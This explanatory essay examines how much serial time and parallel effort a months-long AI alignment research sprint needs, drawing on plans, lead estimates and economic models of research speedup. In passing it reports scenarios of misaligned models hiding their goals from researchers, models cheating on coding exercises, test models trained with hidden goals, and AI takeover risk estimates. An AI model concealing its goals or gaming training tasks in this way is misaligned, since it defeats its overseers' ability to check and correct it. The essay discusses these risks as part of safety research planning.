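# Serial time and parallel effort in a months-long alignment research sprint

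## What an alignment research sprint is and what can run short

An alignment research sprint is a period of roughly one to twelve months in which an AI developer redirects most of its research effort to alignment. Alignment is the problem of giving an AI system goals and habits that match what its developers intend, so that it behaves as intended even where nobody can check its work. These developers build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and produce each new one largely by scaling, which means training with more computing power and more data. During a sprint, the developer stops or nearly stops scaling and moves the people and machines it used for scaling to alignment.

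A developer's lead is how long it could stop improving its models' capabilities before a competitor caught up. Each day of a sprint shortens that lead by a day. The developer can continue its alignment work after a rival overtakes it, but the rival then has the more capable model, and the developer's findings help only if the rival adopts them.

### Why the time is counted in months

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorted possible responses to misaligned AI by the political will behind them and the time they would leave for safety work. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows about ten years. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company without government support uses its own lead, which Greenblatt assumes to be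 two to nine months, and aims for a quick and possibly "janky" handoff. In a handoff, AI systems take over the work of making their successors safe. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company works with a limited share of the computing power, and Plan E involves almost no effort. His estimates of the risk of an AI takeover run from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. He concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D.

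In 2026 Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote an alignment roadmap as a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human expert) until 2040. The roadmap deals mostly with Plan C. It assumes a lead of one to twelve months and a company whose leaders will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but still lean towards pressing ahead. The competitor that ends the sprint may be American or foreign.

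Greenblatt and Larsen expect the pause to use up most of the lead but not all of it, because the AI systems in charge after a handoff still need some time to proceed carefully. For illustration, if the lead is eight months and two are held in reserve, the sprint has six months for research.

People at the company may lose patience even sooner. *What's the short timeline plan?* asks what to tell a laboratory that expects to build human-level AI by 2027 and will follow any plan that delays it by no more than three months. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead those in authoritarian states, above all China. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, quotes his essay in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough,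 and nobody gave her a clear answer.

### How large the lead is in late 2026

The leading developer has little lead over its American rivals that outsiders can see. In late November 2026, the blogger thezvi reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first on the Artificial Analysis index only at its most expensive setting. At a more reasonable setting, the top models tied at 62 points. The index combines scores from many tests, but a tie in points doesn't show how many months apart the developers are. It also covers only models that outsiders can use, so a company could be well ahead with a model it has not released.

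Estimates of the American lead over China do come in months, and most of them fall between six and nine:

- ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites the research group Epoch AI for an average lag of about seven months. Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so the article's author adds two months as a personal estimate.
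- 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, and quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, who spoke of "six to nine months".
- On November 27, 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the gap at three to six months in September and thought it might grow to nine, because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models.

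*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published a few days later, gives a shorter lag. It counts how many days open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, took to match the scores of earlier proprietary models. On December 3 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Both figures can be right, because this is the lag of one strong release and Epoch's seven months is an average over many models. The shorter figure matters more for planning a sprint, because a single competitor can end the lead.

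These numbers all measure how far Chinese developers trail while American developers keep advancing. For a sprint, the relevant figure is how long Chinese developers would take to catch up if American developers stopped. ChinaTalk argues that much of China's speed comes from "drafting", a cycling term for riding in another rider's slipstream. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models (distillation), buy training data more cheaply a few months after American companies have paid full price for it, and adopt methods that others have already proven. The Institute for Progress, a think tank the article draws on, estimated that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power should be worth about 13 months by past trends, and that distillation cancels about half of that. ChinaTalk concludes that without any drafting, China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

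The measured lag of 13 months is not a reliable estimate of how long a sprint the United States could run without losing its lead. During a standstill, followers could keep learning from the models that are already public, so they would hardly slow down until they neared the level of those models. If the leader had a better model that it kept private, followers would have to close the remaining gap without learning from it, and that might take longer than the measured lag suggests.

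Which of the two leads applies depends on who stops. A company that sprints alone has only its lead over the next American company, which on the public evidence may be weeks. The roadmap's longer figures are easier to reach if the US government holds back all American developers for as long as it can without losing to China, a variant that Greenblatt and Larsen also allow for. The limit is then the lead over China, and about six months is plausible.

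### What a developer can add and what it cannot

Within that limit, a developer can increase almost every input to research. It can hire researchers or move them from work on more capable models, and it can reassign the computing power that the next large training run would have used. With more people and machines, it can run more experiments at once. It can also use its own models for research tasks, running as many copies as its computers will hold. Greenblatt and Larsen add that research requires the judgment to tell which questions are worth asking and which results to believe, which adding more people does not automatically provide. A company can run short of this judgment in the middle of a sprint even when it has researchers and machines to spare.

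The company cannot increase calendar time, but it can try to lengthen the lead. The roadmap lists "buying time" among its priorities, for example by using AI labor to develop ways of verifying an international agreement or to show governments how large the risks are. Such efforts work by changing what competitors and governments do, not by making experiments run faster.

Preparing for a children's party shows the difference between effort and time. Suppose the host needs a cake and sixty sandwiches. The cake takes 15 minutes to mix, 45 to bake, 60 to cool and 15 to ice, and each step can start only when the previous one has ended. The sandwiches take three minutes each and can be made in any order. A host who works alone makes sandwiches while the cake bakes and cools, and finishes everything after three and a half hours. With one helper, everything is ready after two and a quarter hours.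 Ten helpers would not make it ready any sooner, because the cake alone takes that long.

Making the sandwiches is parallel effort, work that several people or machines can do at the same time. The cake needs serial time, calendar time that passes because one step must wait for the result of another. The chain from mixing to icing is the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, which sets the shortest possible duration of the project. The first helper saved 75 minutes and the other nine saved nothing. To be ready sooner, the host would have to change the cake, perhaps by baking a thinner one that cools faster. If the cake collapses as it leaves the oven, that adds a full hour to the critical path, no matter how many people are helping.

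Alignment research contains both kinds of work. Suppose that researchers must train a model for two weeks before they can tell what to try next. Six such rounds take twelve weeks, nearly all of a three-month sprint, whether ten people or five hundred are waiting for the results. The larger group can try many more variants in each round, but it can't complete more rounds.

### Whether a few months could be enough

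In their roadmap for a sprint, which they describe as a very rough draft, Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C. They recommend the plan only as the best use of too few resources. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is more pessimistic about short efforts. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he says that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but not in three months and probably not in one year. Kokotajlo and Larsen wrote *AI 2040* together with four other people, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. All three men would rather have years, and how much a few months of work would improve safety remains an open question.

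Kokotajlo's main reason is that some failures stay hidden until it is too late to correct them. A capable model with the wrong goals may realize this and hide it until it no longer needs to, so researchers cannot quickly and reliably tell whether their last change worked. If he is right, this would severely damage a sprint, because the case for extra people and machines rests on many rounds of trying something and looking at the result. Greenblatt and Larsen take the same danger seriously. They would study it partly on models that researchers have deliberately given comparable faults, but they concede that the findings may not carry over to a model that is really hiding something. They also list three ways their methods could fail: researchers may notice that a method gives them nothing to improve against or no way to tell whether they have succeeded, the rounds may be too slow to succeed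 in time, or a method may fail while everyone believes it works.

He also expects delays to add up. He foresees several changes in how developers build AI between present systems and superintelligence, with many training runs within each, and he thinks developers will more than once have to halt, reassess and restart a run with a different design, as with the collapsed cake. Each restart lies on the critical path, so a sprint with time for one may not have time for three.

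Kokotajlo points out that safety measures can also slow a developer down. Current models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people and other programs can read. A model that reasoned in internal numerical representations ("neuralese") might be something like five times more efficient, a figure he offers only as an illustration, but it would be much harder to monitor. A developer that gives up such a gain for safety needs longer to reach any given level of capability. Another of his examples is less clearly an argument against a sprint. Companies train models on coding exercises, some of which a model can pass only by cheating, and because the companies are racing, none of them makes it a top priority to remove all of these exercises. Checking exercises is easier to divide among many people, so a company that suddenly had several hundred free engineers could get through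 a great deal of it in three months.

His last argument is from experience. He says that most things take more than three months, and that making a mind that is smarter than its makers and shares their values will hardly be an exception. That is a reasonable prior, but he names no comparable problems or durations, so a planner cannot use it to decide between an estimate of nine months and one of nine years.

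The gap between three months and many years comes partly from different goals. Kokotajlo is considering the whole path to superintelligence, while a Plan C sprint aims for AI systems at about the level of human experts that are trustworthy enough to continue the research themselves. For something close to that target, he is optimistic that researchers with "a couple years and huge investment", and the freedom to retrain and redesign, could produce expert-level AI that is honest and cooperative, although not provably so in every situation. Two years is still twice the longest lead that the roadmap assumes. He would rely on those systems for the rest of the path. He thinks a decade of purely human research would probably not be enough, but a billion honest AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed might finish in a few years. Kokotajlo reports that researchers at the Machine Intelligence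 Research Institute expect the effort to fail before that stage, because the people in charge will approve systems that only seem aligned. That mistake would be easier to make with a deadline a few months away.

Kokotajlo proposes the long, verified slowdown described in *AI 2040*, but he and his co-authors give it or something like it only a 5 to 20% chance of happening. His median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, and he expects that nobody will solve alignment in time. These forecasts are the best argument for planning a sprint anyway, because if no government secures the years he thinks are necessary, a willing developer may have only a few months.

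## Sorting the work by how much must be done in sequence

Before moving several hundred people to alignment, a developer would want to know which parts of the work the extra people could speed up and which would take just as long without them. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a toy model of this difference. He was arguing against researchers who justify work that makes AI more capable by saying it helps alignment even more. The numbers in his model are illustrative.

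### A thousand person-years that take at least 25 years

Suppose that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into 180 chunks that each take one person five years, so 180 people working at the same time could finish them in five years. Soares thinks it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half of the time, which yields the same 900 useful person-years. The other 100 person-years consist of four chunks of 25 years each. Every step in one of these chunks builds on the one before, so extra people cannot shorten it.

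Ten people would need 100 years for all of this, and twenty would need 50. Forty people would need 25 years, with four of them taking one long chunk each and the other 36 each completing five short chunks in a row. More people would save no time. If there were 184 people, 180 of them would finish the short chunks after five years and then wait twenty years for the other four. In general, n people need at least 1,000/n years, and never less than 25. With forty or more people, the duration is set by the serial work, which is a tenth of the total.

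Soares used the model to illustrate a bad trade. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the long chunks. A project that brings AGI two years closer makes that impossible, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the other work.

On these figures, a six-month sprint would cover 2% of each long chunk and could finish one only if somebody had started it more than 24 years earlier. Soares considers even 25 years fast for this kind of work, so anyone who shares his view should expect little from a sprint unless its goal doesn't require the long chunks.

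The arithmetic is more useful to a planner in weeks than in years. Suppose, for illustration, that a 26-week sprint needs 1,000 person-weeks of work, with 900 in five-week chunks and 100 in four 25-week chunks. The chunks can be done in parallel, but one person must do the work within each chunk in sequence. A company with 40 people finishes in week 25. A company with 400 people also finishes in week 25, and 216 of them never have anything to do. If the four people on the long chunks start two weeks late because they are waiting for access to a model, both companies miss the deadline by a week. If those four find a way to do their work in 20 weeks, a company with at least 49 people finishes five weeks earlier.

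### Observing models and building concepts

Soares's rule of thumb is that work parallelizes better the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave, because many people can make different observations at once. He considers work more serial the more it depends on having the right concepts or a theoretical framework, and he places much of current alignment research in between.

Soares's clearest case of parallel work is what he calls "AI psychologizing". If researchers had an AI whose thinking was comprehensible in principle, and good enough tools for looking inside it, a large number of people could study it until they understood what it was thinking and how. He doubts researchers will get that far, but if they did, he can imagine most of the person-years spent on alignment going into this study.

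His examples of serial work are general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. He finds it hard to imagine either happening without one researcher withdrawing for several years to rework the basic concepts. He also thinks that technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas. The people who replace those ideas tend to be a new generation, trained well enough in the old framework to see the problem and young enough to look for a different framework. If alignment needs three such replacements, five years will hardly be enough, however many people join the field.

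These examples all come from mathematics and theoretical physics. They show that some intellectual work requires long chains of sequential steps, but they don't show how much of alignment research does.

Other people can help a researcher with a serial task even if they cannot share it. In a discussion of Soares's argument, one suggestion was to take over all the researcher's other chores, including cooking and mowing the lawn, and to have experts on call to answer questions that the researcher would otherwise have to look up. Einstein had this kind of expert help when the mathematician Marcel Grossmann introduced him to the geometry that general relativity needed. A company in a sprint could afford a great deal of such help for a few people, and saving a week on the longest chain of serial tasks can shorten the whole project by a week.

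### Why good researchers may not add up

Soares also claimed later that skilled alignment researchers do not seem to "stack". They would stack if a team four times as large finished in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, newcomers who are good enough to lead research usually pursue their own direction and do not speed up anyone else's. He reports that he tried several ways to get them to lead research in the same direction, so that the work would take much less serial time, but failed.

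If he is right, a sprint has a problem even where the work could be divided. A company that hires four leading researchers may get four research programs, each moving as slowly as before. The extra programs have some value, because one may succeed where the others fail.

One critic objects that nobody should have expected stacking. If a thousand people can build a nuclear power plant in a certain time, a million people will not build it a thousand times faster. Large projects normally scale imperfectly, and alignment is not special in this respect. The critic adds that coordinating people is a separate skill, that good researchers should not expect to have it, and that even successful managers may fail many times before they succeed. On this view, a researcher's few failed attempts are weak evidence against stacking. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks stacking is impossible, but a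 sprint has no time for many failed attempts.

In another reply, a researcher who has worked in academia guessed that two competent people interested in the same topic have a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200 of seeing a new problem similarly enough, and getting on well enough, to make each other more productive. Ten researchers form 45 pairs. If his guess applies to each pair separately, the chance of even one good match among them is only about 4 to 20%, which would help explain why a small field has produced few. A hundred researchers form 4,950 pairs, which should include roughly 5 to 25 good matches. The guess is rough, but it suggests that a large company could find some partnerships that Soares could not. The company would have to find them before the sprint, since trying people out together takes weeks.

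### How much of alignment is like mathematics

Engineering parallelizes much better than mathematics, and critics of the toy model cite the speed of technical progress in wartime. Defenders answer that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve. They say that once somebody has found the framework, an enormous number of engineers could help carry it out.

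The Manhattan Project fits both positions. It began in 1942 and employed more than 100,000 people, who built the first atomic bombs in about three years. But physicists had discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, so the project started with its central idea already known. Adding people to a sprint might bring similar gains only in the parts of alignment where researchers already know what they are trying to build.

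The size of those parts depends on the goal. Some of Soares's critics agree that his argument applies to a complete theory of alignment, one that holds for AI of any capability, but think that the first step needs only methods that work on systems about as capable as humans, even if nobody can fully explain why they work. Those systems could then help develop the methods for their successors. This is also the reasoning behind the handoff in Greenblatt's Plan C. This approach postpones the long chunks until after the sprint, when AI researchers may get through them faster. It fails if even the first step needs concepts that nobody has yet.

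Paul Christiano, then working on alignment at OpenAI, thought in 2018 that researchers could probably do without such new foundations. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he says he mainly disagrees with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about whether AI that resembles existing machine learning systems can be made safe. The institute's researchers thought this almost hopeless and wanted to step back and understand intelligence in a different way. Christiano thought it was more likely than not possible. He put the chance that hindsight would clearly favor his view at 50 to 60%, and the chance that it would clearly favor theirs at 10 to 20%. How serial the work is depends largely on who is right, because much of the work would be building and testing things if existing methods can be made safe, but would otherwise begin with years of theory.

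Even conceptual work can be done in parallel with experiments. Christiano was studying two ways to train AI that is smarter than its overseers. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, in the hope that the honest side wins. In iterated amplification, a human trains a weak AI, uses several copies of it as assistants while training a slightly stronger one, and repeats this many times. Christiano thought it most important to find out whether these schemes were a good idea at all, which is partly a philosophical question. OpenAI's safety team built systems and ran experiments alongside this conceptual work, because an experiment can rule out a scheme that looks sound on paper and can also help researchers understand it. People outside machine learning could work on the same questions at the same time. For example, philosophers could study when debate leads to the truth, and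 experimenters could watch humans debate.

Overlapping the work this way wastes effort when someone has already built the system and the theory turns out to be wrong. In a sprint, that risk is usually worth taking because the company has many people and few weeks. But some work must still be done in sequence. In iterated amplification, each AI helps train the next, so the generations must be trained one after another no matter how many people are available.

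Christiano also describes research at Ought, a nonprofit on whose board he sat, into whether and how complex problems can be broken into pieces that individual people can solve without understanding the whole. A sprint needs something similar so that several hundred newcomers can start quickly, without each first having to learn what the others know. In 2018 he still considered it an open question how well problems can be divided this way.

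A further objection to Soares's advice to favor serial work is that nobody can tell in advance which work is serial. Researchers often find out only by trying many things in parallel. Interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally, looks like work that many people can do in parallel, but researchers first had to discover how to interpret the networks behind current language models at all, which may have taken a chain of discoveries made in sequence. This gives planners a reason to look for such chains early and to expect their first list of dependencies to miss some.

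### The tasks of a sprint

A planner has to ask how well people can divide each task among themselves and what the task must wait for. Soares's rule of thumb deals mainly with the first question, but the second often matters more in a sprint, because a task that a hundred people could finish in a week is still late if it cannot begin until week 15.

Behavioral evaluations, which test what a model does in chosen situations, are easy to divide among researchers because most tests do not depend on the results of others. Red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, is also easy to divide. Both can begin on the first day with a company's existing models. But tests of whether a repaired model is safe cannot start until that model exists.

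Researchers also train misaligned test models with a known fault, such as a hidden goal, to check whether their methods can find or remove it. Separate teams can work on different faults in parallel. Each model still has to be trained, and retrained if the fault does not appear as intended.

Interpretability tools fall between the two kinds of work. Inventing a tool is closer to building concepts, but once it exists, many people can apply it to different parts of a network, much as in Soares's psychologizing example. Researchers also need test models to check the tool on, so they may have to wait for those models even after the tool is finished.

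Changes to training are the most serial of these tasks. Researchers diagnose a problem, change the training, train a model and look at the result before deciding on the next change. Adversarial training, which Christiano discusses as a way to make models more reliable, combines parallel and serial work. An adversary searches for situations in which the model behaves badly, and developers use them in further training. Hundreds of people can search at once, but the next round of searching can't start until the model has been retrained.

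Final validation of a fix has to come after all other changes to the model, because any later change could undo what the tests established. Most of the tests can run in parallel. More people can also help think of unusual situations to test, which matters because, as Christiano notes, a model can do what its developers want on the kind of data it was trained on and something catastrophically different elsewhere. But a test that follows a model through a two-week assignment takes about two weeks, and extra people can only run more such tests at once.

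### A critical path with assumed durations

The table arranges eight such tasks in a 26-week sprint. The durations and dependencies are all assumed for this example, and a real company would have to work out the dependencies for itself. Spare weeks are the number of weeks a task could run late without delaying the end of the project.

| Task | Must wait for | Assumed weeks | Earliest start and finish | Spare weeks |
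|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Evaluate the current model | nothing | 3 | 0–3 | 1 |
| B. Build misaligned test models | nothing | 4 | 0–4 | 0 |
| C. Build interpretability tools | nothing | 6 | 0–6 | 10 |
| D. Check the tools on the test models | B, C | 2 | 6–8 | 10 |
| E. Develop a change to training on small models | A, B | 5 | 4–9 | 0 |
| F. Retrain the large model | E | 6 | 9–15 | 0 |
| G. Red-team the retrained model | F | 3 | 15–18 | 0 |
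| H. Validate the fix | D, G | 4 | 18–22 | 0 |

The tasks would take 33 weeks if done one after another, but only 22 with enough people to start each task as soon as possible. The critical path is B, E, F, G and H, which takes 4 + 5 + 6 + 3 + 4 = 22 weeks. C and D share their ten spare weeks, so if the tools are ten weeks late, any delay in checking them will extend the sprint.

If the company doubles the interpretability team and finishes the tools in three weeks instead of six, the project still ends in week 22. If it instead puts the extra people on red-teaming and cuts that from three weeks to one, the project ends in week 20. Interpretability may be the harder and more interesting problem, but in this plan the extra people are more useful as red-teamers, although they can't start that work before week 15.

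Preparation can shift the critical path. If the company builds the test models before the sprint begins, it saves four weeks of work but shortens the project by only one week, because the change to training must then wait for the three-week evaluation of the current model. If the company also finishes that evaluation beforehand, the project ends in week 18.

The plan leaves no time to recover from a failure. If validation shows in week 22 that the fix does not work and the researchers have to develop a new change, they need another 18 weeks and finish in week 40. Even if they see at once what went wrong and only have to retrain, red-team and validate again, they finish in week 35.

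With more people and better preparation, a second attempt might fit. If the company completes A and B before the sprint, cuts red-teaming to one week and validation to two, and has the interpretability tools ready on time, the first attempt ends in week 14. If it fails and the remedy is obvious, the second ends in week 23, three weeks before the deadline. If the researchers need a new idea and again take five weeks to develop it, the second attempt ends in week 28, two weeks too late.

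## Calculating what extra researchers and computing power buy

The 26-week plan above assumed that extra people could cut red-teaming from three weeks to one. To check such an assumption, a planner needs a rule relating team size to the speed of the work. Computer science and economics offer several, which give similar answers when a team doubles but very different ones when it grows a hundredfold, because only some of them set a limit on speed.

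### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that a program gains less and less from additional processors if some of its steps must run in sequence. Let s be the serial share, the fraction of the original running time that goes to those steps, and suppose that n processors divide the rest evenly. The new running time, as a fraction of the old, is

s + (1 − s)/n

With s = 0.3 and n = 10, this comes to 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37, so the program runs 2.7 times as fast. A hundred processors raise that only to 3.26, and the limit for any number of processors is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Reducing the serial share helps more than adding processors. With s = 0.15, ten processors run the program 4.3 times as fast.

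The same formula works for people if s is the share of a project that extra staff cannot shorten. It gives the same kind of limit as the 25 years in Soares's toy model.

Engineers can measure s for a computer program. *GIGA-Lens 2.0* (2026) reports timings for a program that models galaxies whose gravity bends the light of more distant objects. Its developers ran it on 2 to 32 graphics processors and fitted serial shares of 1.7 to 3.2% for its three stages. Even with a serial share of 3.2%, 32 processors are only about 16 times as fast as one. These figures are the most favorable ones, since they leave out several seconds of start-up time in each stage and apply only to the largest jobs, which keep every processor busy.

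Nobody has fitted a serial share for an alignment project in this way. A closer comparison is mathematical proof, where many steps depend on earlier ones. In *FormaTheoria* (2026), AI agents wrote out the proof of a group theory theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They did this once in sequence and once with independent parts in parallel. The parallel version took less time, but the agents had to process no less text.

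Amdahl's law tends to overestimate how much extra people speed up the divisible part of the work. It assumes that ten people do that part exactly ten times as fast as one, without duplicating work or spending time on coordination.

### The parallelization exponent

Economists who study research usually account for duplicated work with a power law, in which n times the researchers give n^λ times the rate of progress. The parallelization exponent λ normally lies between 0, where extra people add nothing, and 1, where twice the people make progress twice as fast. One reason to expect a value below 1 is that when two research teams find the same algorithm, the second discovery adds almost nothing, whereas a factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output.

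At λ = 0.4, ten times the staff gives 2.5 times the pace, and at λ = 0.7 it gives 5 times. To double the pace, a company would need 5.7 times the staff at λ = 0.4 and 2.7 times at λ = 0.7. The pace has no ceiling, so at λ = 0.7 a hundred times the staff would give 25 times the pace.

This rule also treats researchers as interchangeable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), an economist at GovAI, argues that the standard growth model implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The objection applies to a sprint too, because a company that hires or reassigns 450 people does not get 450 more of its best alignment researchers.

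### Trammell's ceiling

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, criticizes the standard models for setting no limit on how much parallel effort can speed up research. His example is a team trying to speed up production at a robot factory. However many of today's engineers join the team, the factory's productivity will not double within ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

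He proposes that the scarcer of two things limits usable research effort. One is research inputs, such as people and machines. The other is what he calls parallelization technology, the means of dividing the work, carrying out the parts, coordinating them and combining the results. If a company has 500 researchers but can organize useful work for only 200, the other 300 add nothing until it finds a better way to organize them.

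This ceiling can rise during a project, unlike the one in Amdahl's law. In the factory, an accurate enough simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell also gives the example of tools that coordinate teams of AI agents. But raising the ceiling is a research problem that takes time, and each experiment still involves some waiting because parts of its computation have to run in sequence.

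Trammell thinks the means of organizing research have usually kept up with the number of researchers, so a shortage of researchers has been the more important limit. He is concerned about the sudden arrival of huge numbers of AI researchers. A company that multiplies its alignment staff by ten within weeks faces a smaller version of the same problem, because it has no time to develop its organization to match.

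### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Greenblatt and the forecaster Eli Lifland approached the question with a thought experiment. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&amp;D automation*, imagine three AI companies with the same total computing power for research, 10 million H100-years. (An H100-year is what one of Nvidia's H100 chips can compute in a year.) The companies differ in the time they have and in their staff:

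| Company | Time | Researchers and engineers | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | nobody above the median of a frontier company |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | like a future frontier company |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | all world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who think fifty times as fast as humans, so they fit fifty years of work into one calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. They argue that if reducing labor slows progress that much, a comparable increase should speed it up by about as much. They therefore expect AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is twenty times.

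They allow for diminishing returns by making the increase in headcount much larger than the decrease. Going from 800 to 4,000 people at an exponent of 0.7 has about the same effect, roughly a factor of three, as going from 4,000 to 200,000 at 0.3. The rest of the guessed speedup comes from more time to think and from better researchers, and a sprint that relies on human staff can get very little of either.

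The comparison has several weak points, most of which Greenblatt and Lifland discuss. People need time to start a task and to switch between tasks, so a year may be worth far more than 52 separate weeks. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate. They note that fifty years may also be worth more than fifty single years, but they expect shortening a year to a week to hurt more than extending it to fifty years helps. This makes their estimate for AutomatedCorp less certain, but also means that a large staff with little time may achieve less than you would expect from its total hours.

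Another objection is that if AI companies already have about the right mix of staff and computing power, removing staff could do much more harm than adding staff does good. Similarly, a wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water harvests far less, but a hundred times the water hardly helps on the same land. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 without research stalling. A critic replied that the field had years to adapt its methods to each new ratio of computing power to staff, whereas a company would struggle if its ratio suddenly became very different. That reply is especially relevant to a sprint, which changes the ratio within weeks.

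They use another thought experiment to answer anyone who thinks returns diminish right at today's level of labor. Aliens who think fifty times more slowly than humans, but have the same chips, could make the same comparison, and their step up to AutomatedCorp would be like the human step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Without specific evidence about where returns run out, humans have no more reason than the aliens to think they have just reached that point. This is a fair argument for treating the two steps alike, but it doesn't show how large either step is. The factors of ten and twenty and the exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 are all judgments rather than measurements.

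### Why nobody has measured the exponent

Other published values of λ are no better supported. Forethought, a research nonprofit, uses 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, but says it knows of no good evidence about the value.

Tadepalli estimates that research staff at frontier developers has grown about 2.4-fold a year, while algorithmic efficiency, the work AI systems can do with the same computing power, has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Each doubling of cumulative research has therefore come with about 1.07 doublings of efficiency. Tadepalli's comparison also includes central estimates of this ratio of 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models.

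These ratios combine the duplication of effort with the rate at which ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so they are not estimates of λ. Tadepalli shows that growth data cannot separate the two effects. The historical record would look the same if λ were 0.6 or if it were 0.3 and ideas got harder to find at half the rate. But a company that multiplied its staff by ten overnight would work 4 times as fast if λ were 0.6 and only twice as fast if it were 0.3. That ambiguity may be tolerable when planning over decades, but a sprint is too short for ideas to become much harder to find, so its pace depends mostly on λ.

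Trammell proposes an experiment that would separate them. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed period. They could then see at what group size agents start to duplicate each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

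Before a sprint, a company could estimate λ by running a small trial with its own staff. If a team of five and a team of twenty worked on the same problem for two weeks and the larger team got twice as far, that would suggest λ = 0.5, because 4^0.5 = 2. The result of one trial would be noisy, and the trial would require a problem with a score that both teams accept. But the company would have at least one observation of its own people doing the kind of work it plans to expand.

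### How well computing power and people replace each other

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, so extra staff may be of little use without more machines. According to Forethought, researchers interviewed for the scenario *AI 2027* thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. If a company had ten times as many staff sharing the same machines, each person would then work at 60% of the usual speed. Ten people would do the work of six, before any loss from duplicated work.

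Economists describe this relationship by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which companies increase the computing power they use per worker when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits progress. At σ = 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

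Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for frontier AI research. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each, they compared wages with the price of computing power, and computing power for research with the number of employees. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labor and computing power strong substitutes.

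They then replaced raw computing power as an input with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The same data now gave σ = −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so here people and experiments are close to perfect complements.

The answers conflict because calculations became cheaper while experiments grew larger. Companies could buy far more calculations for the cost of an employee, and they did, which looks as if they were substituting computing power for labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, labor became cheaper relative to experiments, yet companies did not replace experiments with people.

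Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had figures for how computing power was split between research and training only for OpenAI in 2024, when research received a third as much as training. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore rests on an assumption, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. When they calculated the price of computing power differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make researchers and computing power weak complements instead of strong substitutes.

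Most of this disagreement matters less than it seems for a company about to multiply its staff by ten. The table uses the usual formula, the CES production function, with equal weight on labor and computing power. It doesn't account for researchers duplicating each other's work.

| σ | Where the value comes from | Pace with 10 times the labor, same computing power | Limit with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
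| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, raw computing power | 4.6 | none |
| 1 | a common simplifying assumption | 3.2 | none |
| 0.89 | Whitfill and Wu, different prices | 2.9 | about 325 |
| 0.7 | US manufacturing, labor and capital | 2.4 | about 5 |
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | 1.0 | 1.0 |

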